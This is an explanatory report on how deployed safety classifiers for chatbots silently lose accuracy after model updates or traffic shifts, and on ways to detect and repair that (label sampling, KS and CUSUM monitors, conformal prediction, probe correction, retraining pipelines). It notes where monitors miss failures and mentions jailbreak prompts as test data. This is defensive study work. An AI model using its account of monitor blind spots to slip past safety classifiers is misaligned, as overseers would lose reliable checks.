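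Shire and Kim tested this explanation by shifting and stretching the old scores to match the average and spread of the new ones. If μ₀ and σ₀ are the old average and standard deviation for harmless prompts, and μ₁ and σ₁ are the new ones, an old score x becomes

μ₁ + (x − μ₀) × σ₁ / σ₀

In 63 comparisons with predictions recorded in advance, this simple adjustment reproduced the change in the false positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 about 90% of the time. Shifting the scores without stretching them did so 73% of the time.

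Most of the large changes occurred when an instruction-following model replaced a base model, a swap few clients would make in a working chatbot. Four of the comparisons were closer to an ordinary upgrade from one released chat model to its successor.

| Update | New false positive rate as a multiple of the old | Recall before and after | ROC-AUC before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |
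| Llama 3 8B Instruct to Llama 3.1 | 2.3 | 77.3% → 83.9% | 0.981 → 0.981 |
| Qwen2 7B Instruct to Qwen2.5 | 1.0 | 74.3% → 69.7% | 0.979 → 0.975 |
| Phi-3 mini to Phi-3.5 mini | 1.2 | 73.2% → 74.1% | 0.978 → 0.977 |

After the Mistral upgrade, the probe missed nearly two-thirds of harmful prompts, up from about a quarter. A client would have had little warning, because blocking fewer messages leads to fewer complaints. The Llama upgrade also added default text to the system prompt, which may explain part of the change in results after that upgrade.

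After the Phi upgrade, the probe made 2.2 times as many false positives on a separate set of 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. The upgrade looks harmless in the table because an average over ordinary prompts can hide a change that affects one group of users.

Checking ROC-AUC after an update would miss almost all of these failures. In a wider set of 156 comparisons, which used different layers of the models, an alarm based on ROC-AUC caught only 1.9% of the cases in which the false positive rate had doubled or halved. A client can instead keep the harmless prompts it used to set the threshold, score them with the new model and set the threshold again. In the nine comparisons where Shire and Kim report this repair in detail, it brought the average false positive rate back to within 2% of its target. The repair may not restore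 the old recall, which for the base Mistral model fell from 39.6% before the update to 35.1% with the new threshold.

The probes in this study detected harm, and a topic-relevance probe might be more or less stable. A classifier that uses another company's embeddings has a similar weakness, since a new embedding model would change its input. An output classifier that reads only text avoids this problem, but the new chatbot's answers may be longer than those in its development data or phrase refusals differently.

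## How can a failing classifier be noticed and repaired?

A classifier that has begun to fail produces no error message. If the health ministry's topic-relevance classifier misses a request for a limerick, the user gets the limerick and has no reason to complain, and the log records the message as passed. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, points out that a fall in accuracy from 95% to 80% gives no signal until somebody supplies correct labels, which may take days or weeks.

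Suppose the ministry's chatbot gets 20,000 messages in March and another 20,000 in April. In April a new kind of off-topic request becomes popular, and the classifier misses all of it. (The numbers are invented.)

| | March | April |
|---|---|---|
| Correct blocks | 650 | 650 |
| Wrong blocks | 350 | 350 |
| Off-topic messages passed | 190 | 1,300 |
| Share of messages blocked | 5% | 5% |
| Precision | 65% | 65% |
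| Recall | 77% | 33% |

Staff who read only the blocked messages would find the same precision in both months. They couldn't calculate recall, because it also depends on the off-topic messages that the system let through.

### Labelling a sample of messages

The basic remedy is for staff to label a random sample of passed messages as well as blocked ones. In March, say, they label 200 of the 1,000 blocked messages and find that 130 are off-topic, which suggests 650 correct blocks in total. They also label 400 of the 19,000 passed messages and find four off-topic ones. That is 1%, or about 190 misses in total, so

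recall = 650 / (650 + 190) ≈ 77%

This estimate is rough because the sample contains only four off-topic messages. The true number of misses could plausibly be anywhere from about 75 to 480, which would put recall between 57% and 90%. But a sample of the same size in April would contain about 27 off-topic messages, so 400 labels are enough to reveal a collapse in recall.

Lawyers who use classifiers to search large document collections have the same problem. According to ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, sampling only the discarded documents can lead them to overestimate recall. If the ministry sampled only passed messages and assumed that all 1,000 blocks were correct, it would calculate a recall of 84%.

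Staff can find more misses per label by sampling some scores more heavily. Suppose the threshold is 0.8, and 1,000 of the passed messages scored at least 0.3 while 18,000 scored lower. Staff label 200 from each group, so each labelled message represents five messages in the first group and 90 in the second. If group g has N_g messages, of which staff label n_g and find m_g off-topic, then

estimated misses = Σ (N_g / n_g) × m_g

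With 20 off-topic messages in the first group and one in the second, the estimate is 20 × 5 + 1 × 90 = 190. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a similar method for daily estimates of how often people see content that breaks a platform's rules. The classifier's scores affect only which items get labels, and the weights correct for that, so the estimate doesn't depend on the blocking threshold.

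In *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025), sampling equally from ten bands of scores reduced the spread of recall estimates from 0.034 to 0.014. It worked well there because low-scoring paragraphs were very rarely about wages, the topic being classified. In the ministry's example, a single low-scoring message accounts for 90 of the 190 estimated misses, so the estimate would be 100 if staff had found no such message and 280 if they had found two. Misses with low scores are the hardest to count, so the ministry shouldn't reduce its labeling work by skipping low-scoring messages.

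A language model can label many more messages than staff can, and staff can correct for its mistakes by labelling a random part of the same sample. Suppose a model labels 3% of 5,000 messages that the classifier passed as off-topic. Staff also label a random 300 of these messages and mark six as off-topic, while the model marked nine. The corrected estimate is 3% + (6 − 9) / 300 = 2%. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) reports that combining a few human labels with many generated ones led to earlier alarms, and that the gain was larger when the labelling model was more accurate.

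### Comparing new scores with old ones

Between audits, a client can compare recent scores with earlier ones, which requires no labels. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

D = max over x of |F_recent(x) − F_reference(x)|

F(x) is the share of scores at or below x. This invented example compares the latest 100 messages with a reference set from when the classifier worked well.

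| Score x | Reference scores at or below x | Latest 100 at or below x | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 70% | 52% | 0.18 |
| 0.2 | 82% | 60% | 0.22 |
| 0.4 | 90% | 78% | 0.12 |
| 0.8 | 97% | 97% | 0 |

If no gap between these points is larger, D is 0.22. The system still blocks 3% of messages, so counting blocks would not have revealed the change.

Whether 0.22 should raise an alarm depends on how much D varies when nothing is wrong. Leong ran the monitor on 50 streams of unchanged traffic, recorded the largest D in each, and set the alarm threshold at the 97th percentile of those values. For one classifier, a similar calibration gave a threshold of 0.292 with 100 reference scores and 0.187 with 500. The 0.22 in the table would therefore raise an alarm only with the larger reference set.

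*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) points out that a change in predictions is visible without labels but does not establish worse performance, so an alarm doesn't prove that the classifier is failing. Thousands of requests for limericks would change the scores even if the classifier caught every one. A failure can also go unnoticed, because D hardly changes if the classifier gives missed messages the same scores as ordinary ones.

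### How well score monitoring works

Leong tested this monitor on two small encoders and two guard models, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. Each stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 mostly harmful ones, such as reworded requests, requests in mixed languages, and real attempts to get around a chatbot's restrictions. Leong ran each combination of the four models, five kinds of change and two window sizes 20 times, for a total of 800 tests.

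In 694 of 800 test runs (86.8%), the monitor raised an alarm after the change and none on a matching stream without the change. In the other 106, it raised an alarm too early or on the unchanged stream. It never missed a change completely. With a window of 100 messages, successful alarms came an average of 39.7 messages after the change. Averaged over both window sizes, the delay ranged from about 24 to 94 messages, depending on the classifier and the kind of change.

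These results would probably not carry over to a ministry's chatbot, because the test traffic switched from entirely harmless to mostly harmful at a single point. Even a perfect classifier would have set off the alarm, since it would have given the harmful prompts high scores. The study therefore measures how well the monitor detects artificial changes in scores, not how well it detects a loss of accuracy.

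Smaller changes are harder to detect. In a simulation with a steady share of changed messages, the KS monitor needed that share to reach 20% before it detected the change at least 80% of the time. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) test managed this at 4%, but only after about 930 messages. A basic version keeps a running total:

C_t = max(0, C_(t−1) + z_t − k)

Here z_t measures how far the latest score is above its usual average, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. Small increases add up until C reaches the alarm level, while normal scores bring it back towards zero.

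False alarms may be the bigger practical problem. When Leong replaced uniform harmless prompts with a mixture that included creative writing, code and longer conversations, one encoder's KS false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating the monitor on the mixture lowered the rate to 2.6%. CUSUM raised false alarms on every stream in one run, but its false alarm rate barely changed in another.

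The lowest false-alarm rate in the main tests was 2% per 500-message stream. Even that rate would mean a false alarm every two or three days for a chatbot that gets 10,000 messages a day. A client should calibrate the monitor on its own traffic over a realistic period, and respond to an alarm by labeling messages, not by changing the classifier automatically.

### Referring uncertain messages after an alarm

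Leong also tested conformal prediction, which gives each message a set of plausible labels instead of one label. It has three steps:

1. For each of a set of labelled examples, calculate 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave the correct label.
2. Find the value q that about 90% of these results do not exceed.
3. For a new message, keep each label for which 1 minus its probability is no more than q.

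If q is 0.3, a message with a toxicity score of 0.15 keeps only the label "safe", and the system passes it. A message that scores 0.5 keeps neither label, so the system refers it to a person, as it would a message that kept both. As long as new messages resemble the labelled examples, the kept labels include the correct one about 90% of the time. This rate is called coverage.

When reworded harmful prompts replaced harmless ones, coverage fell from 91% to 39.5% for the DeBERTa encoder and from 89% to 17.5% for Llama Guard 3. Leong tried to restore coverage by giving more weight to labelled examples that resembled the new traffic. A small model estimated the resemblance from embeddings. The reweighting raised DeBERTa's coverage to 78.5% but added no more than 1.5 percentage points for the other three classifiers.

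For those three, the small model separated old and new embeddings perfectly, so every labelled example got the same minimum weight. On a collection of real jailbreaks, compressing the embeddings to 32 numbers raised coverage from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma.

The labelled examples were all harmless and the new ones all harmful, a much more extreme change than most clients would face. Leong also didn't measure how many messages the method would refer to a person. This matters because keeping both labels for every message would give 100% coverage but leave staff to make every decision.

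### Regime-Conditional Verification

*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) adds two probes to an existing classifier to estimate how likely each verdict is to be wrong under the client's policy. Both probes use the classifier's internal activations. One checks "safe" verdicts and the other checks "unsafe" ones. If a probe estimates that a verdict is more likely wrong than right, the system reverses it.

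The method uses separate probes because one kind of verdict may be wrong more often than the other. Suppose a single probe gives the same score to a group of texts. "Safe" verdicts make up 90% of the group and are correct 95% of the time, while "unsafe" verdicts make up 10% and are correct 40% of the time. The overall chance that a verdict is correct is

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.895

so a single estimate would leave every verdict alone, while separate estimates would reverse the "unsafe" ones. In the experiments, separate probes gave better agreement with the policy than a shared probe in all 60 paired comparisons.

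Sandoval and Topcu tested the method on three classifiers and two collections of prompts and responses, PKU-SafeRLHF and WildGuardMix. GPT-5 Nano, a small language model, produced the reference labels by applying a written policy. The researchers also compared the same corrected verdicts with the collections' human labels. All figures are percentages, before and after correction.

| Classifier and collection | Agreement with GPT-5 Nano | Agreement with human labels | Harmless texts blocked |
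|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, PKU | 86.4 → 92.6 | 89.2 → 92.2 | 4.9 → 8.0 |
| WildGuard, PKU | 90.6 → 93.2 | 91.7 → 92.3 | 12.0 → 6.7 |
| Beaver, PKU | 78.7 → 92.0 | 81.3 → 91.6 | 1.8 → 8.8 |
| Llama Guard 3, WildGuardMix | 92.3 → 94.3 | 95.0 → 94.6 | 4.1 → 2.6 |
| WildGuard, WildGuardMix | 93.2 → 94.5 | 98.7 → 95.7 | 3.8 → 2.6 |
| Beaver, WildGuardMix | 89.8 → 93.3 | 90.3 → 93.8 | 0.5 → 2.8 |

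Agreement with GPT-5 Nano rose in every case. The largest rise was for Beaver on PKU-SafeRLHF, from 0.787 to 0.920. In that case, the method caught 81% of the harmful texts Beaver had missed, but the share of harmless texts blocked rose nearly fivefold.

Agreement with human labels fell in two cases. GPT-5 Nano agreed with the human labels only 92–93% of the time, so the probes learned its mistakes along with the policy. WildGuard already agreed with the human labels on 98.7% of WildGuardMix, part of which was in its training data, and the correction made it worse. A client should have staff check the labelling model before using its labels to correct a good classifier.

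The method also needs many labels up front. Training and calibrating the probes used 80% of each collection, or roughly 9,000 to 13,000 texts. Like other probes, these need access to the classifier's activations. With only the classifier's score as input, the method caught 22% of Llama Guard's misses on PKU-SafeRLHF instead of 70%.

### Alarms and repairs with the same probes

If the probes are well calibrated on current traffic, the average of their error estimates approximates the classifier's error rate. The monitor counts how often the estimated chance of a correct verdict falls below 0.5 and how often it falls below 0.95. It keeps separate counts for "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts and runs a CUSUM test on each count.

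To test the monitor, Sandoval and Topcu left ten categories of harm out of the probes' training data. They then added one category at a time to traffic checked by Llama Guard 3, raising that category's share steadily from zero to 30% over 19,000 texts. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, when the new category made up a median of 11.5% of traffic. By then, about 7,300 texts had arrived since the change began, roughly 420 of them from the new category.

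A KS monitor on Llama Guard's ordinary scores did nearly as well. It also detected all 100 changes, at a median share of 13.4%, and raised no false alarms on 90 unchanged streams, while the probes' monitor raised 14. A client that only wants an alarm could therefore use the simpler KS test, but the client can also retrain the probes to repair the system.

After an alarm, the client labels 300 new texts, retrains the probes and tests them on another 300. It accepts the update if recall is at most five percentage points below its original level and the false positive rate is at most five points above its original level. Otherwise it labels more texts, up to 1,500 in total including the test set. This procedure repaired 79 of 100 episodes, 64 of them on the first attempt. The median episode required 600 labels.

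A "repair" here means that the system passed the test, even if the new probes were no better than the old ones. Recall improved in only 44 of the 79 repairs, stayed the same in 27 and fell in eight. The median gain was 1.4 points. The test sets were small, and recall had a standard error of three to seven points, so an update could pass or fail by chance.

In one episode where more labels had not fixed the problem, the researchers fine-tuned Llama Guard itself. Its recall rose from 76.3% to 82.5%, but its false positive rate also rose, from 4.7% to 7.5%, and exceeded the permitted limit in four of five runs on a larger test set. Refitting the probes afterwards brought false positives down to about 3%, and all five runs passed. But the unmodified classifier with refitted probes also passed on the larger set, so the fine-tuning may not have been necessary.

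Repeated repairs can make the monitor less sensitive. The researchers added several categories one after another and, after each repair, included the repaired category in the monitor's new reference traffic. In two of five such sequences, the last category raised no alarm, so nobody labelled its texts or learned whether it had caused harm. A regular random audit would still give the client a chance of noticing such a category.

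### DriftGuard and selective retraining

*DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) monitors the overall wording of comments, attacks on identity groups, the classifier's uncertainty, its toxicity scores, and the toxic comments it misses. A large enough change in any of them triggers an update.

The first test compared earlier and later comments from Civil Comments, a collection of online discussions. The overall wording changed too little to trigger an update, and the average toxicity score moved by less than 0.001. But the share of comments that attacked identity groups rose by 3.3 points, and the share that were toxic but missed by the classifier rose by 1.2 points. Both increases triggered an update, but measuring them required labels that a live system might not have. In a second test, on the harder DynaHate collection, uncertainty and toxicity scores changed enough to trigger an update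 without labels.

The update trains a small set of added parameters on 800 examples. The target mixture is 35% toxic comments that the classifier scored low, 25% toxic comments about identity groups, 25% harmless comments that it scored high, and 15% comments about which it was uncertain. For comparison, the researchers also used 800 random examples balanced between toxic and harmless.

| Test and update | Recall | Accuracy | Toxic and missed, share of all comments |
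|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments, none | 84.5% | 81.5% | 7.7% |
| Civil Comments, random | 85.0% | 82.4% | 5.0% |
| Civil Comments, selected | 87.8% | 83.3% | 6.1% |
| DynaHate, none | 71.1% | 55.7% | 15.9% |
| DynaHate, random | 81.7% | 58.6% | 7.9% |
| DynaHate, selected | 85.2% | 60.1% | 8.1% |

The figures for random examples can't all be right. On a fixed test set, higher recall means fewer missed toxic comments, yet the selected examples give higher recall and more misses. Dividing the last column by 1 minus recall gives the share of toxic comments in the test set. For Civil Comments, that share is 50% in the first and third rows but 33% in the second. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that selecting examples works better than choosing them at random.

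The updated classifiers also got new thresholds, chosen on recent data with a target of 85% recall, while the original classifiers kept their old ones, so some of the improvement may have come from the thresholds alone. On DynaHate, the recall and accuracy figures imply that the false positive rate rose from about 63% to 71%, which is far too high for a chatbot. The gain on Civil Comments is smaller but more useful, because recall rose by about three points without more false positives.

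Selecting the 800 examples also requires more than 800 labels, because labels are needed to identify which low-scoring comments are toxic. For DynaHate, the researchers used 3,000 labelled comments, half to choose the threshold and half to select examples.

### Sangfor's self-updating guard model

Sangfor, a Chinese cybersecurity company, retrains a guard model with 1.7 billion parameters whenever it confirms a new kind of failure. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, some of whom work at the company, describe a process in five stages:

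1. **Finding a failure.** Staff collect new attack techniques from customers, internal tests and published research. The system also looks for groups of at least 30 live messages unlike anything in the training data.
2. **Confirming it.** Staff decide whether the examples show a real gap, and write a description of it.
3. **Generating data.** Language models write about 4,000 harmful and harmless examples, and other checks remove or repair bad ones.
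4. **Selecting data.** The system keeps every example on which the current guard model is wrong or unsure, plus some easier ones.
5. **Retraining and testing.** Training starts again from the base model, using the selected examples from every round so far.

To find unfamiliar messages, the system compares a message's embedding e with its ten nearest neighbours in the training data, e₁ to e₁₀:

novelty = (1/10) × Σ (1 − cos(e, e_i))

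A novelty filter measures how different each new message is from the training data. It keeps a message if that difference is greater than for 99% of the training examples, each compared with the rest of the training data. Staff then judge whether a group of the kept messages shows a new harm, a harmless change of subject, or noise.

Sangfor releases the new model if its F1 on the new problem is at least 0.95 and its F1 on each earlier problem has fallen by no more than 0.05. If F1 on the new problem is below 0.90, the system generates new data. In other cases, it adds a stage of reinforcement learning that penalises the remaining mistakes, especially missed harm. After two failures, people take over.

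An update takes about 16 hours, or 24 with the extra stage, and includes about two hours of human work. The company's previous process took 40–90 hours. From April to June 2026, the new process closed 14 of 15 new scenarios. The exception involved a language that the models writing the training data handled poorly.

Updating the model reduced both missed harmful messages and wrongly blocked harmless ones. In a test about gambling, the share of harmful messages caught rose from 43% to 99%. In a test of role-play messages, the share of harmless messages wrongly blocked fell from 67% to 2%. The model also kept its general abilities, as F1 on six general test sets changed by between −0.002 and +0.030 over six updates.

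The 16 to 24 hours exclude the time before anyone notices a failure, which could be much longer. "Closed" means that a model met Sangfor's release rule. Ming and colleagues give no before-and-after error rates for all live traffic. The process handles only single messages and single exchanges, so it might not repair failures that depend on a longer conversation. Human confirmation takes time but makes it harder for attackers to corrupt the training data by flooding the system with misleading messages.

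### Choosing a repair

The studies suggest rough costs for each kind of repair, although they used different classifiers and tests.

| Repair | Labels | Speed | Risk of regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the threshold | None to restore the false positive rate if the client has kept known harmless messages; more to measure recall | Minutes | Reducing one kind of error increases the other |
| Refit a thin layer, such as probes | Median of 600 per episode, after thousands for the first fit | Mostly the time needed for labelling | Moderate, and easy to reverse because the classifier stays the same |
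| Retrain the classifier | 800 selected examples in DriftGuard; at least 30 confirmed examples and about 4,000 generated ones at Sangfor | 16–24 hours at Sangfor | Highest, because any earlier behaviour can change |

The scores of the missed messages help determine which repair to try. In the ministry's March sample, 10% of the 1,000 passed messages with scores from 0.3 to 0.8 were off-topic. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would therefore catch about 100 more off-topic messages but block about 900 more legitimate ones, so the ministry should try refitting or retraining instead. Moving the threshold would be the right repair if an update to the chatbot had raised all the scores by a similar amount.

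An update can improve a classifier's average performance while making it miss cases it used to catch. In one test in *STRAL* (2026), a study of computer-security alerts, an updated classifier detected 3,000 attacks that the original had missed but missed 2,328 that the original had detected. In another test, a stricter process accepted only one of 511 proposed updates. That update added 1,935 detections without losing any, but the process required 25,550 labels.

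Few clients could afford that many labels, but the ministry can run the old and new classifiers on the same fixed test set and read every message that only the old one classified correctly. It could let through a few more limericks if the update wrongly blocks fewer claims, but it should reject any update that blocks questions about an overdose. It should then run the new version in shadow mode on live traffic and keep the old one ready to switch back to.
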